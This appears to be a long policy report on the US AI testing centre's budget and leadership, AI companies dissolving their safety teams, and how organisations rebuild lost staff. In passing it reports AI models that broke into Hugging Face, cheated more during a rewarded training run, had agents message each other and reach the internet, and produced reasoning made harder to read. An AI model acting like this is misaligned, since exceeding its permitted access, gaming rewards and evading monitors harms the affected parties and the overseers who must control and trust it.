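The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for federal agencies to replace or improve their computer systems. Transformer reports that the loan is $10 million split across two years, and includes the 2026 share in its total of about $15 million for that year. Agencies generally have to repay at least part of what they receive. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* reports that the fund's managers required repayment of at least half of new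 investments from February 2024, and began to favour full repayment in May 2025. If either rule applies to the centre, it will have to repay some of the money from its later budgets. A loan is better suited to buying computers than to hiring, because salaries continue after the loan runs out.

### Three directors gone in eighteen months

Kelly's departure in February 2025 was fairly ordinary, since appointees of one president often leave under the next. The changes in 2026 were more unusual. In April the centre chose Collin Burns, a well-regarded former Anthropic researcher, as its director, and the White House removed him four days later. Transformer reports that people attributed the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic.

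There is a reasonable case for keeping some distance between a testing body and the companies whose models it tests, and a director who has just left one of them could look partial. But nobody seems to have applied this principle consistently, since Christiano, who had led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended, stayed in his post. If the administration ruled out everyone who had worked at a leading AI company, it would exclude many of the people who know how to do the tests.

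Chris Fall, who had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term, took over the same month and resigned in July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The Commerce Department gave no reason for the resignation, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, so it is unclear whether it was related to the centre's treatment that summer.

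Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University who runs NIST, also became the centre's acting director and still held both jobs in November. NIST has more than 2,500 staff, so the centre was likely to get only a small part of Raman's time. An acting director may also hesitate to make long-term commitments that a permanent successor might want to undo, such as hiring a new team or agreeing to a year of tests with a company.

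All of this affected who could negotiate with companies, defend the centre's budget and insist that inconvenient results be heard, even if the headcount did not fall. This matters a good deal because the centre has no legal powers.

### Tests without publication or influence

In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website describing the testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. The agreements seem to have continued. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. The latest assessment on the centre's web page is of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. In August members of Congress began asking why publication had stopped, and in November the Associated Press found that it had not resumed.

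A testing body can have good reasons to withhold a result. A detailed account of how to get past a model's safeguards would help attackers, and a company may share an unreleased model more willingly if the results stay private. But these reasons apply only to parts of a report, and the testing body can usually publish a summary that omits those parts. If the centre stops publishing entirely, outsiders also cannot check the quality of its tests or learn whether it warned anyone about a model that later caused harm.

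The halt also contradicted the administration's budget plans. In its fiscal year 2027 submission, NIST asked for $5 million for research and "the publishing of evaluations of frontier models", meaning the most advanced ones. NIST proposed to measure the centre's success by how many reports it published, with a target of eight in 2027 if Congress granted the increase and four if it did not. If the halt lasts through 2027, the centre will miss both targets even if it keeps testing models.

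The centre also had little influence over the largest decisions about AI that year. In June the Commerce Department, which houses the centre, temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The centre seems to have tested one of them days before it went offline. Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities and met with Anthropic. But Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle among people close to the president, including the White House chief of staff and the treasury secretary, in which the test results seem to have had little effect. Transformer found that the centre had similarly little influence when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT 5.6.

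Transformer notes another sign of weakness. In the documents published with these models, OpenAI and Anthropic credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American centre with finding none. This suggests weakness but does not prove it, because the centre may have shared its findings privately with the companies or with security agencies. It does show that outsiders cannot tell what the centre contributes.

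The centre kept testing and, according to Transformer, kept some of the strongest technical staff in Washington. Its staff and budget hardly changed, but it lost capacity because it had less authority to act on its findings. The effect resembles that of the programme cuts Weingast described, except that the administration did not cut the budget.

### Closer to the White House

On 12 October 2026 CNA carried a report by the news website The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had already invited both men to help manage the centre about six months before.

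The known changes are smaller than those planned. The Associated Press reported in November, citing two former officials, that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Neither account shows that anyone has changed employer or that the centre has formally left the Commerce Department.

A White House official told The Information that the reason for the move was poor coordination with the Commerce Department, which had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI. The events of June partly support this argument. The centre tested a model but had little effect on what happened next, and an office that reports to the president's advisers at least has a chance of reaching them in time. Some supporters of the move also expect it to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Britain's government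 gave much the same reason for moving its own institute to the Cabinet Office in July.

Critics worry that if the centre's staff answer to political advisers, those advisers could soften or withhold findings that embarrass a favoured company, or emphasise findings that embarrass one out of favour. Burns's removal makes the second possibility hard to dismiss. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, added that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter, which favours secrecy and gives less attention to consumer protection and civil rights.

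Publishing the centre's results would settle some of this disagreement. An office close to the president can still be credible if outsiders can read its results and see when a decision departs from them. Now that the reports have stopped, the public cannot tell whether the White House is listening to the centre or overruling it.

It is also unclear how much testing the government intends to do itself. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy. Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, said the government would not simply wait for companies to report on their own work. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* summarises an interview in which Kupor suggested that independent auditors could examine companies while officials kept the ability to verify the results. That could give the centre a larger role supervising the auditors, or leave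 it with little to do. Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn told the Associated Press the mission of government evaluators becomes unclear when officials also encourage companies to test themselves and hire outside evaluators.

The 2026 appropriations law requires agencies such as NIST to give Congress 45 days' notice of layoffs, and bars them from reorganising or moving money between programmes except as the law provides. NIST followed this procedure in April 2026, when it notified the appropriations committees of a reorganisation that, according to its charts, merged several semiconductor offices. These rules offer some protection against another attempt at mass dismissal, but much less against a change of director, a ban on publishing or an informal request to report to somebody else.

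### Requests for more money

While sidelining the centre, the administration asked Congress to enlarge it. For fiscal year 2026, NIST (2025) requested no programme increases. For 2027 it requested one, an extra $16 million for the centre, although the same budget would cut NIST's laboratories by nearly 14 per cent. The request for the whole Commerce Department was 12.4 per cent below the 2026 appropriation (James 2026, *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*).

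Officials have given the centre's proposed budget as both $27 million and $28 million. The budget submission starts from $11 million and adds $16 million, while *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) adds $17 million. The difference is about $950,000 for inflation across NIST's AI programme, which the submission had already included in the $11 million.

The extra money would pay for 34 new posts, but only 25 full-time equivalents in the first year, because NIST assumes that filling the posts will take time. Less than a third of the money would go on pay and benefits, and much of the rest on research contracts, other services, equipment and communications. Even so, 25 more people could well double the centre's staff.

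Most of the new research posts pay about $144,000 or $169,000, which is good for a government job but low by the standards of AI companies. Kratsios acknowledged the problem at a House hearing in July, and said that the centre should recruit talented people for "tours of duty", meaning a few years between other jobs. This is a realistic way to hire, but it means that staff will regularly leave. *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026) reported that in March the centre was already inviting AI experts to apply as its work expanded.

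Support for a larger centre is broad. In April, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a letter urging Congress to raise the 2027 budgets of NIST and the centre above current levels. City Journal's *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), from the free-market Manhattan Institute, argued that the centre had the right focus but too little capacity. OpenAI also asked for more money for the centre, even though it is one of the companies whose models the centre tests.

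### The bill and its ceiling

Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) would write the centre into law. He argued in January that it was "unhealthy" for each new administration to set up its own agency, and that the work needed continuity. Kratsios agreed that putting the centre into law was important. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026.

The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal year 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called this insufficient and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill's progress. According to Transformer, a procedural rule prevents a bill from granting an agency more than a ceiling set by the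 House Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million for this purpose. The amount therefore reflects what could pass and does not seem to be based on the centre's workload.

The $100 million figure is not much firmer. Obernolte admitted that no one yet knew exactly how much the centre would need, and in July said only that the true requirement was "closer to" that amount. An earlier discussion draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan also gave the centre $100 million, but would have moved it out of NIST and had it license the private auditors who inspect AI companies. The draft stalled because it would also have overridden many state AI laws, a step most Democrats opposed. Testing models and licensing auditors require different numbers of staff, so Congress cannot settle the budget until it decides what the centre will do.

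H.R. 9363 also caps the number of "critical technical experts" the centre may hire. Obernolte proposed an amendment to remove the cap but withdrew that too. If the cap stays and is low, extra money would buy computers and contracts but not the researchers the centre most needs. The bill orders a study of whether to move the centre elsewhere in the Commerce Department or make it a separate agency within the department. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the departments of Energy, State or War instead, because Commerce exists mainly to promote economic growth and may find it awkward to report that a leading American product is unsafe.

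Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research group, told Transformer that with $20 million the centre could do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". Bullock expected Congress to act in short bursts after long quiet periods, much as the theory of punctuated equilibrium predicts, and thought a frightening event might start one. That month OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Obernolte cited the attack as proof of the centre's urgency. The summer's break-ins led to £120 million in Britain within about three months, but by mid-November they had produced no new appropriation for the US centre, and the bill does not seem to have reached a full House vote.

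| Amount | What it is | Where it stood in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million a year | appropriation, fiscal years 2024 to 2026 | provided |
| $10 million over two years | loan from the Technology Modernization Fund | in the centre's 2026 funds |
| $27–28 million | administration's request for fiscal year 2027 | awaiting Congress |
| $20 million a year | authorisation in H.R. 9363, fiscal years 2027 to 2032 | approved in committee |
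| $100 million a year | Obernolte's estimate of the need | amendment withdrawn |

The administration has asked for more than the bill would authorise, and even the bill's $20 million would need an appropriation each year.

The appropriation for 2027 has moved slowly. The House Appropriations Committee approved its version of the Commerce bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The bill gave NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than the administration wanted, so a large increase for the centre would have to come from funding for other research. On 12 November, Senate appropriators were still working from a draft, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).

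Congress had passed none of its regular appropriations bills when the fiscal year began on 1 October. The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* describes a stopgap law that funds military construction until 11 December, largely at 2026 levels. The same law presumably covers the Commerce Department. If so, the centre began its fourth year with funding at an annual rate of $10 million, and it cannot count on the money for the 34 new posts until Congress passes a full-year budget.

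## How AI companies dissolve their safety teams

Companies rarely have to announce that they are closing a safety team, so outsiders often learn of it from a departing employee or a leaked memo. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has closed three such teams since 2024. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had closed a fourth, which the company denies.

### Four routes

Some companies dismiss their safety staff. Others close what remains of the team after its leaders leave. A company can also move the members into different product or research groups, or keep the team but narrow its responsibilities. The consequences usually differ between these approaches.

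| Route | People | Budget | Authority to delay a release | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | lose their jobs, often the same day | the company saves or reassigns it | ends unless another group takes it over | stay with the company, often without a handover |
| Leaders leave, then closure | leaders go elsewhere, others change teams | money for unfilled posts lapses | passes to a committee or to more junior staff | leaders can arrange a handover before they go |
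| Dispersal | keep their jobs under new managers | merges into the budgets of the host groups | passes to managers who also have products to launch | end up in several groups |
| Narrowed remit | stay | may not change | covers fewer risks | stop for the risks the team drops |

Few safety teams have had a formal right to block a release. More often, the head of the team could argue to the chief executive for a delay, and that influence ends when the company eliminates the position.

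Twitter made the most abrupt cut. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and about a week later dismissed roughly half its staff, including almost all of its machine-learning ethics team. The team had published research on faults in Twitter's own algorithms, including bias in a tool that cropped photographs. Twitter, now called X, became part of Musk's AI company xAI in 2025 and does not seem to have replaced the team.

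Microsoft's ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's principles, had about 30 people in 2020. In a reorganisation in October 2022, Microsoft moved most of them elsewhere, leaving about seven. It dismissed those seven in early 2023 while cutting 10,000 jobs across the company. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's internal rules. In 2024 it reported that more than 400 people worked on responsible AI, over half of them full-time.

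Google's Ethical AI group lost both its leaders within three months, but Google kept the group. Timnit Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Google said she had resigned, but she said she had been fired. In February 2021 Google dismissed the other leader, Margaret Mitchell, and accused her of moving confidential files out of the company. It put an executive, Marian Croak, in charge, and in May she promised to double Google's AI ethics research staff to 200. Google does not seem to have published a later count that would show whether it did. Much of its safety research now takes place in Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory it formed through a merger in 2023.

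Meta dispersed its Responsible AI team in November 2023. Most members went to the group building generative AI products, and others went to the group running the computing systems behind them. Since February 2025, Meta has had a written framework for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release.

Of the ways a company can dissolve a safety team, narrowing its remit is the hardest to see from outside. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out how it tests for catastrophic risks. Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist, reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad of the update overall but criticized OpenAI for quietly dropping a promise to test versions of its models given extra training in risky fields such as bioengineering.

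### OpenAI's safety teams, 2023 to 2026

| Team | Period | What its leaders did next | Where the other staff went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | both left OpenAI | research teams |
| AGI Readiness | to October 2024 | left for non-profit policy work | chief economist's group and other teams |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to early 2026 | became "chief futurist", then resigned | other teams |
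| Preparedness | late 2023 to July 2026, or still open | moved to other work inside OpenAI | existing teams, by subject |

OpenAI's Superalignment team had the most ambitious task, to work out within four years how to control systems more intelligent than people. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the team the same week. OpenAI explained that it was integrating the group "more deeply across its research efforts", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Leike complained that the team had struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it a fifth of the company's supply.

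The team had been losing people for months. One member resigned in February, and in April OpenAI fired two more over alleged leaks. Transformer checked ten people, excluding administrative and communications staff, who had contributed to a December 2023 announcement of the team's research grants, and found that only three were still at the company. One of the three was Collin Burns, whom the White House removed from the American testing centre two years later. Fortune (2024) reported in August that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had left. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Obsolete later gave Fortune's figure as more than half.

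OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence. Its senior adviser, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024 after six years at OpenAI and told colleagues in the same message that the team would break up. He left on friendlier terms than Jan Leike. Brundage wanted to publish more freely, and OpenAI offered to support his work after he left. The team's economists moved under the company's new chief economist. Brundage also arranged to pass some projects to Joshua Achiam, who was then building the Mission Alignment team.

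Rosie Campbell, who had worked with Brundage, left soon afterwards. According to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*, she gave both the closure of AGI Readiness and Brundage's departure as reasons. This is only one case, but it shows that dispersing a team can cause further resignations even when the company offers everyone another role.

Mission Alignment lasted about sixteen months. When OpenAI broke it up in early 2026, it moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made Achiam "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam resigned that July. Superalignment had done technical research, whereas Mission Alignment's job, according to Data Phoenix, was to explain OpenAI's mission to employees and the public and to make sure the company's internal operations were consistent with it. Gizmodo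 therefore seems wrong to treat the team as Superalignment's successor. Any projects Brundage handed to Achiam in 2024 needed to be reassigned again less than a year and a half later.

### Did OpenAI close Preparedness?

OpenAI created its Preparedness team in late 2023 to assess whether its models could cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, and to design protections. The team changed heads often. OpenAI moved its first head, Aleksander Mądry, to reasoning research in July 2024. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, then stepped down in spring 2025 to work on health-care applications as a self-described "intern".

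At that point an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work. A Safety Advisory Group of employees, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, decided which protections a model needed. OpenAI later restored the role of head of preparedness and recruited Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to fill it. Infobae's *OpenAI elimina el equipo dedicado a analizar los riesgos* (2026) reports that Scandinaro moved in the summer of 2026 to work on AI that can improve itself.

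The Financial Times described this last change as the end of the team, and many outlets repeated the story. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded Preparedness and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Engadget apologised for the first version of its article, *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), and said that the only change was Scandinaro's departure as head. In *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), Constantin noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report, that nobody appeared to have lost a job, and that neither side disputed that the work was divided by subject.

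The disagreement is therefore mostly about what counts as a team. If the members still work together without a head of their own, OpenAI has removed a management post, but if they work in separate groups that share only Jain as a superior, it has dispersed them. OpenAI's statement named nobody below Jain as responsible for all three subjects, which makes dispersal somewhat more likely.

The reported reasons also conflict. Infobae, following the Financial Times, links the change to an effort to cut secondary projects and focus on ChatGPT before OpenAI goes public. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, as saying the changes would bring "deeper integration" between safety, security, research and model development. A company will probably assign fewer people to preparedness if it considers the work secondary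 than if it wants every team to include it.

Other safety leaders left that summer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Agarwal, Achiam, the head of safety systems Johannes Heidecke, and the head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, who had stayed less than a year. An unnamed source told Axios that the executive departures were a long-overdue clearing out of weak leaders. But those who left also included commercial executives such as the chief revenue officer, so the remark is weak evidence about the safety staff in particular.

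### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, without closing any team. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks. METR and the research group Redwood Research had examined OpenAI's records of the attack.

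Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, gives the fullest account of how OpenAI dismissed three researchers. On 1 September a news site described a technique in OpenAI's new model, Astra, that made its reasoning harder for people to read. OpenAI suspected a leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their phones and found that some had sent disappearing Signal messages to Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist. A week later the company dismissed all three. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to reporters.

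OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear rules on sensitive information, in a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in public, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also told reporters that the violations had happened more than once and did not only involve outside evaluators. A spokeswoman said using Signal was against the company's rules but was not the sole reason for the firings.

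The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside OpenAI. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had blamed how he communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. But "talking to METR was my job", he wrote. Balesni said the company had objected to how much he talked to outside safety groups. He said OpenAI had authorised him to discuss with Greenblatt a proposal for keeping models' reasoning readable, and that he had removed company secrets from it first.

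Wang said the stated reason in her case was repeated access to an executive's email. She said she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove that access, and that she then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem, which leaves the actual problem unclear.

Outsiders cannot settle this, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. The company has good reason to keep its designs secret. Anthropic also forbids its employees to discuss model architectures with METR staff, even though it agreed that autumn to give those staff access much like that of its own employees. Still, if Korbak's account is right, OpenAI had not made its rules clear even to the person it had chosen to deal with METR. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the three, in their letter to OpenAI's board,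 asked the company to set out how staff may work with outside groups. OpenAI says it strongly agrees with the letter's recommendations, and it could easily show this by publishing such rules.

Disputes over confidentiality also preceded Google's dismissal of Mitchell and OpenAI's dismissal of the Superalignment researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Companies may use confidentiality rules as a pretext, but safety researchers may also break such rules more often than other staff because their work involves talking to outsiders.

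Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. He has an interest in saying so, but his claim is plausible whichever account of the dismissals is true, since the remaining staff may not know what the three did either. If they are afraid, the dismissals reduced safety capacity by more than the loss of three people.

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI at about the same time. He had led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of advanced models. In a resignation essay quoted by the blog thezvi, he argued that AI companies should run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection against human error. He wrote that in three and a half years he had never knowingly met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. Achiam, who had left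 by then, called the core of the criticism correct.

### xAI

Former employees of Musk's xAI complain that the company hardly had a safety team to dissolve. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reported in 2026 that half of the company's founders had left. One former employee told The Verge, a technology news site, that many staff had become disillusioned with the sexual content from xAI's chatbot, Grok, and with the lack of safety standards. Another said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", and that Musk had pushed for a less restricted model because he saw safety measures as censorship.

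Musk said publicly that xAI had reorganised to "improve speed of execution" and had to part with some people. This explains some of the departures but does not address the claims about safety. Those claims come from two unnamed former employees, so they are weak evidence of how many safety staff xAI employs. However, Grok's sexualised images, which Anneliese Dodds raised in the House of Commons, suggest that its safeguards were poor.

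### Separate teams or embedded staff

OpenAI defends its reorganisations by arguing that safety staff achieve more inside the groups that build models than in a separate unit. In July 2026 it put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose job now covers both research and safety. In a memo quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. In a separate statement he said that safety staff should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counts the July change as the second such merger in less than two years.

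The argument has some merit, because a separate team that receives a finished model can report a fault but may have no time to fix it, while researchers who take part in training can change what the model learns. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) partly supports this. Before the attack, cheating by the models had increased during a training run that rewarded it, and people inside the training group were best placed to correct that.

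The same document also contains evidence for a central team. OpenAI used software to monitor models' reasoning in many of its training runs, but not in the tests where the attack began. The company estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. One internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand its importance. Embedded staff can easily miss such gaps because each group looks after its own models. These failures happened before Chen's merger, so they are not evidence against it, but they are problems the merged team has to fix.

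Embedded researchers may also hurt their own pay and promotion prospects by delaying a product launch, because both depend on a manager who wants the launch to happen. A company can reduce this problem by embedding most of its safety staff but keeping a small central group that reports to the board. Microsoft had roughly this arrangement after 2023, with many people in product groups and a central office to write the rules, although that office did not report to the board.

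Three kinds of evidence would show whether embedding works, and one is how many staff stay. A fair test would list everyone in a team on the day it closes, count how many still do safety work at the company a year later, and compare their turnover with that of other employees. OpenAI does not seem to have published such figures. Of the seven people named above who led its four teams, four had left the company by August 2026, two had moved to work outside safety, and only Scandinaro appears to have stayed in a related field.

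Leaders are not a representative sample of staff, however, and turnover at OpenAI is high in any case. Obsolete found that only five of the 29 OpenAI authors on four papers Brundage co-wrote in 2019 and 2020 still worked at the company in October 2024. Without a comparison group, it is easy to blame a reorganisation for departures that would have happened anyway.

A second kind of evidence is who has the right to stop a model. In September 2024 OpenAI gave a committee of its board the power to delay a launch over safety concerns, but the committee's members depend on what employees tell them. OpenAI's 2025 framework does not name the members of its staff advisory group. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI promised clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve restarting it. For the most serious alerts, the staff on call should now pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes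 that the alarm is false. This gives fairly ordinary employees real power over training, testing and other use of the models, but does not let them block a launch.

The third is whether tests finish before release. The public record for 2025 is poor. In April, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing time from months to days, a description the company called unfair. Obsolete noted that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, on the grounds that it was not one of its most advanced models. It also noted that OpenAI released a research tool weeks before publishing the tool's safety report. Google also released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a report, so the problem was not limited to OpenAI or its reorganisations.

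According to Robinson, OpenAI did publish a safety report with each major launch. A launch-day report shows that the company completed some tests in time, but not that it ran the right ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused its own employees' access to a model built for long tasks because the model had failed in ways that the pre-release tests did not cover.

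## What is lost when experienced staff leave, and how long rebuilding takes

An organization that loses half its staff can sometimes refill the posts within two or three years. Regaining the lost experience takes much longer, and the work may suffer in the meantime. Most of the delay follows from simple arithmetic, and a few agencies have lost staff so suddenly that researchers could measure the effects.

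### The arithmetic of regrowth

Next year's staff equal this year's staff times (1 − exit rate), plus hires. A hypothetical testing institute starts with 100 people. For two years, a quarter of the staff leave each year and the institute hires nobody. After that, 10 per cent leave and the institute hires 20 people each year.

| Year | What happens | Staff at end of year | Of whom there before the cut |
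|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 25% leave, none join | 75 | 75 |
| 2 | 25% leave, none join | 56 | 56 |
| 3 | 10% leave, 20 join | 71 | 51 |
| 4 | 10% leave, 20 join | 84 | 46 |
| 5 | 10% leave, 20 join | 95 | 41 |
| 6 | 10% leave, 20 join | 106 | 37 |

Headcount passes its old level in the fourth year of rebuilding, but only about 37 of the 106 people were there before the cut. If 15 per cent of staff kept leaving each year, recovery would take six years. If the institute hired only 10 people a year, with exits at 10 per cent, it would never get back to 100, because departures would almost equal hires as it neared that size.

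Experience recovers more slowly than headcount because the institute can hire skilled outsiders but not people who already have six years' service there. If the institute had stayed at 100 staff, with ten people leaving and ten joining each year, about 53 of them would have served at least six years. When headcount recovers after the cut, 37 people have served that long. Their number keeps falling for two more years, to about 30, because the institute recruited nobody during the cut. The number passes 53 again in the tenth year of rebuilding.

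Training slows the recovery further. Suppose each recruit does half the work of an experienced colleague in the first year and takes up a fifth of one colleague's time. In the first year of rebuilding, the institute has 71 people, including 20 recruits, but they do the work of about 57 experienced staff, hardly more than the 56 did before hiring resumed.

### Who leaves first

The formula assumes that everyone is equally likely to leave, so it probably underestimates what is lost. Governments usually pay by grade, so two people in the same grade earn about the same even if one is far better at the job. Companies pay more for the better one, who therefore has more reason to leave.

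Suppose everyone on a team of testers earns $170,000 and would leave only for a job paying at least $100,000 more. Anyone with an offer above $270,000 has already gone. Then a hiring freeze and a change of director make the job less attractive, and people will now leave for an extra $50,000. The next to go are those with offers between $220,000 and $270,000, who are the most sought-after people still on the team. Each further disappointment has the same effect. The gap between salaries and outside offers is especially wide in AI, as the European AI Office found when it tried to hire.

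The argument that the best staff leave first has limits. Outside offers reflect what companies want, so a lawyer who is brilliant at drafting demands for information may get fewer of them than an average engineer. Some people also stay because they believe in the work. None of the studies below measures the skill of those who left, so the claim rests mainly on reasoning about pay.

### Two agencies that moved to Kansas City

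What happened at the US Department of Agriculture closely resembles the worked example. In 2018 the department announced that it would move most of two research agencies out of Washington. The Economic Research Service (ERS) studies farming, food and trade, and the National Institute of Food and Agriculture (NIFA) awards roughly $2 billion a year in research and education grants. The department wanted to recruit people with a background in agriculture, be closer to the farmers and universities it served, and save on rent and salaries. In June 2019 it chose Kansas City and gave staff about four months to decide whether to go.

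In *Agency Relocations* (2022), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, tracked permanent full-time staff through the move. Each agency had fewer than 330 people, so the effects are easy to see.

| End of fiscal year | ERS staff | More than two years at ERS | NIFA staff | More than two years at NIFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 317 | 250 | 321 | 275 |
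| 2018 | 273 | 229 | 288 | 236 |
| 2019 | 210 | 177 | 197 | 165 |
| 2020 | 193 | 88 | 183 | 56 |
| 2021 | 246 | 83 | 246 | 51 |

About 10 per cent of staff left each agency in 2018. In 2019 about 44 per cent left ERS and 55 per cent left NIFA. The year-end figures for 2019 in the table are probably too high, because the department was slow to record transfers. By July 2020 each agency was down to about 150 people.

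Headcount then recovered quickly, but experience did not keep up. In June 2022 ERS had 285 permanent full-time staff and NIFA had 323, both more than in 2018, although ERS was still below its 2015 level. At the end of 2021 headcount was 10 per cent below its 2018 level at ERS and 15 per cent below at NIFA, while the number of staff with more than two years' service was down by 64 per cent at ERS and 78 per cent at NIFA. The number of Black employees also fell, from 60 to 21 at ERS and from 134 to 47 at NIFA.

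Both agencies recovered faster than the invented institute because they hired faster. In two years ERS recruited 137 people, equal to half its 2018 staff, and NIFA recruited 186, equal to nearly two-thirds. They could do this because the department had moved the posts without abolishing them. An agency that loses staff because its budget was cut cannot readvertise their jobs so soon.

As its staff shrank, the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service published half as many journal articles and research reports in 2020 as in 2018, according to Government Executive (2023). It kept up the regular outlook reports that the law requires and cut back on research it was not required to produce. An understaffed AI office would probably do the same, answering letters with legal deadlines and postponing the study of new risks.

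The loss of seven of its eight budget staff in 2019 delayed NIFA's regular payments to state universities. The last replacements arrived only in February and March 2020, and by 31 March NIFA had made none of the 454 payments due. By the same date in 2019 it had made 99 per cent of its payments, though in 2017 it had made only a third. Nearly all the money had gone out by the end of May 2020. The loss of managers also slowed the recovery, because the agencies had too few people left to make hiring decisions.

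But by 2021 ERS was publishing about as many research reports as in the years before the move, and NIFA was processing competitive grants faster than at any time in the previous five years, even though 79 per cent of NIFA's staff had been there two years or less. This is decent evidence that some public work depends more on having enough staff than on having experienced staff. Staff morale, as measured by a government survey, was also higher in 2021 than before the move.

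However, GAO counted reports and days, and did not judge whether the reports were as good or the grants as well chosen as before. Conditions for rebuilding were also unusually favorable. After the pandemic began, the department let many people work from anywhere, and NIFA hired 71 people into permanently remote jobs between August 2021 and May 2022. Some of the recovery therefore came from dropping the requirement to live in Kansas City.

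Before choosing a site, the department estimated in briefing papers that 65 to 75 per cent of ERS staff would leave if the agency moved out of the Washington area. Yet when it calculated the savings from the move, it assumed that nobody would leave. GAO concluded that the savings estimate was probably unreliable because it left out the cost of recruiting and training replacements and the work lost before they were in place.

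### What elections do to a workforce

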